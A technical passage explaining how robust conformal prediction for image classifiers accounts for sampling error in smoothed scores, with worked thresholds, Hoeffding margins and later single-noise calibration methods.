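The proof assumes exact averages, but the procedure must estimate them from noisy copies of the calibration and test images. The 2021 version treated the estimates as exact. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out this gap in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* and closed it with Hoeffding's inequality.

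The correction can be surprisingly economical. If every image uses the same number of copies, the estimated scores of the calibration images and the clean test image are exchangeable, so τ needs no correction for sampling error at calibration. Two errors at the test image remain. The clean image's exact average may be higher than its estimate, and the attacked image's estimate may be higher than its exact average. If each exceeds a margin m with probability at most β, the threshold

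Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + m) + r/σ) + m

fails to include the true label with probability at most 2β more than the calibration allows. One therefore calibrates for a failure rate of 10% − 2β instead of 10%. The number of classes doesn't matter, because the guarantee concerns only the true label.

The margins make the prediction sets much larger unless many copies are sampled. With 256 copies and β = 0.001, m is 0.116, and the threshold in the example rises from 0.77 to 0.97. Nearly every label then enters the set, so it is valid but useless. With 10,000 copies, the threshold rises only to 0.81. Yan and colleagues found that the corrected method often returned every label, and they changed the scores and the training to get smaller sets. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), Zargarbashi and Bojchevski turned each score into a yes-or-no event, which allows the tighter Clopper-Pearson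 bound.

Later work removes the estimate altogether. Zargarbashi and colleagues generalise an approach from 2025 that adds noise once to every calibration image and once to the test image. The conformal guarantee then averages over the noise, so there is no sampling error to correct. The method requires a stricter calibration level, Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), which the proxy also uses. Keeping the true label in 90% of sets under attacks of size σ/2 requires calibrating for 96.3% on unattacked images with noise added.
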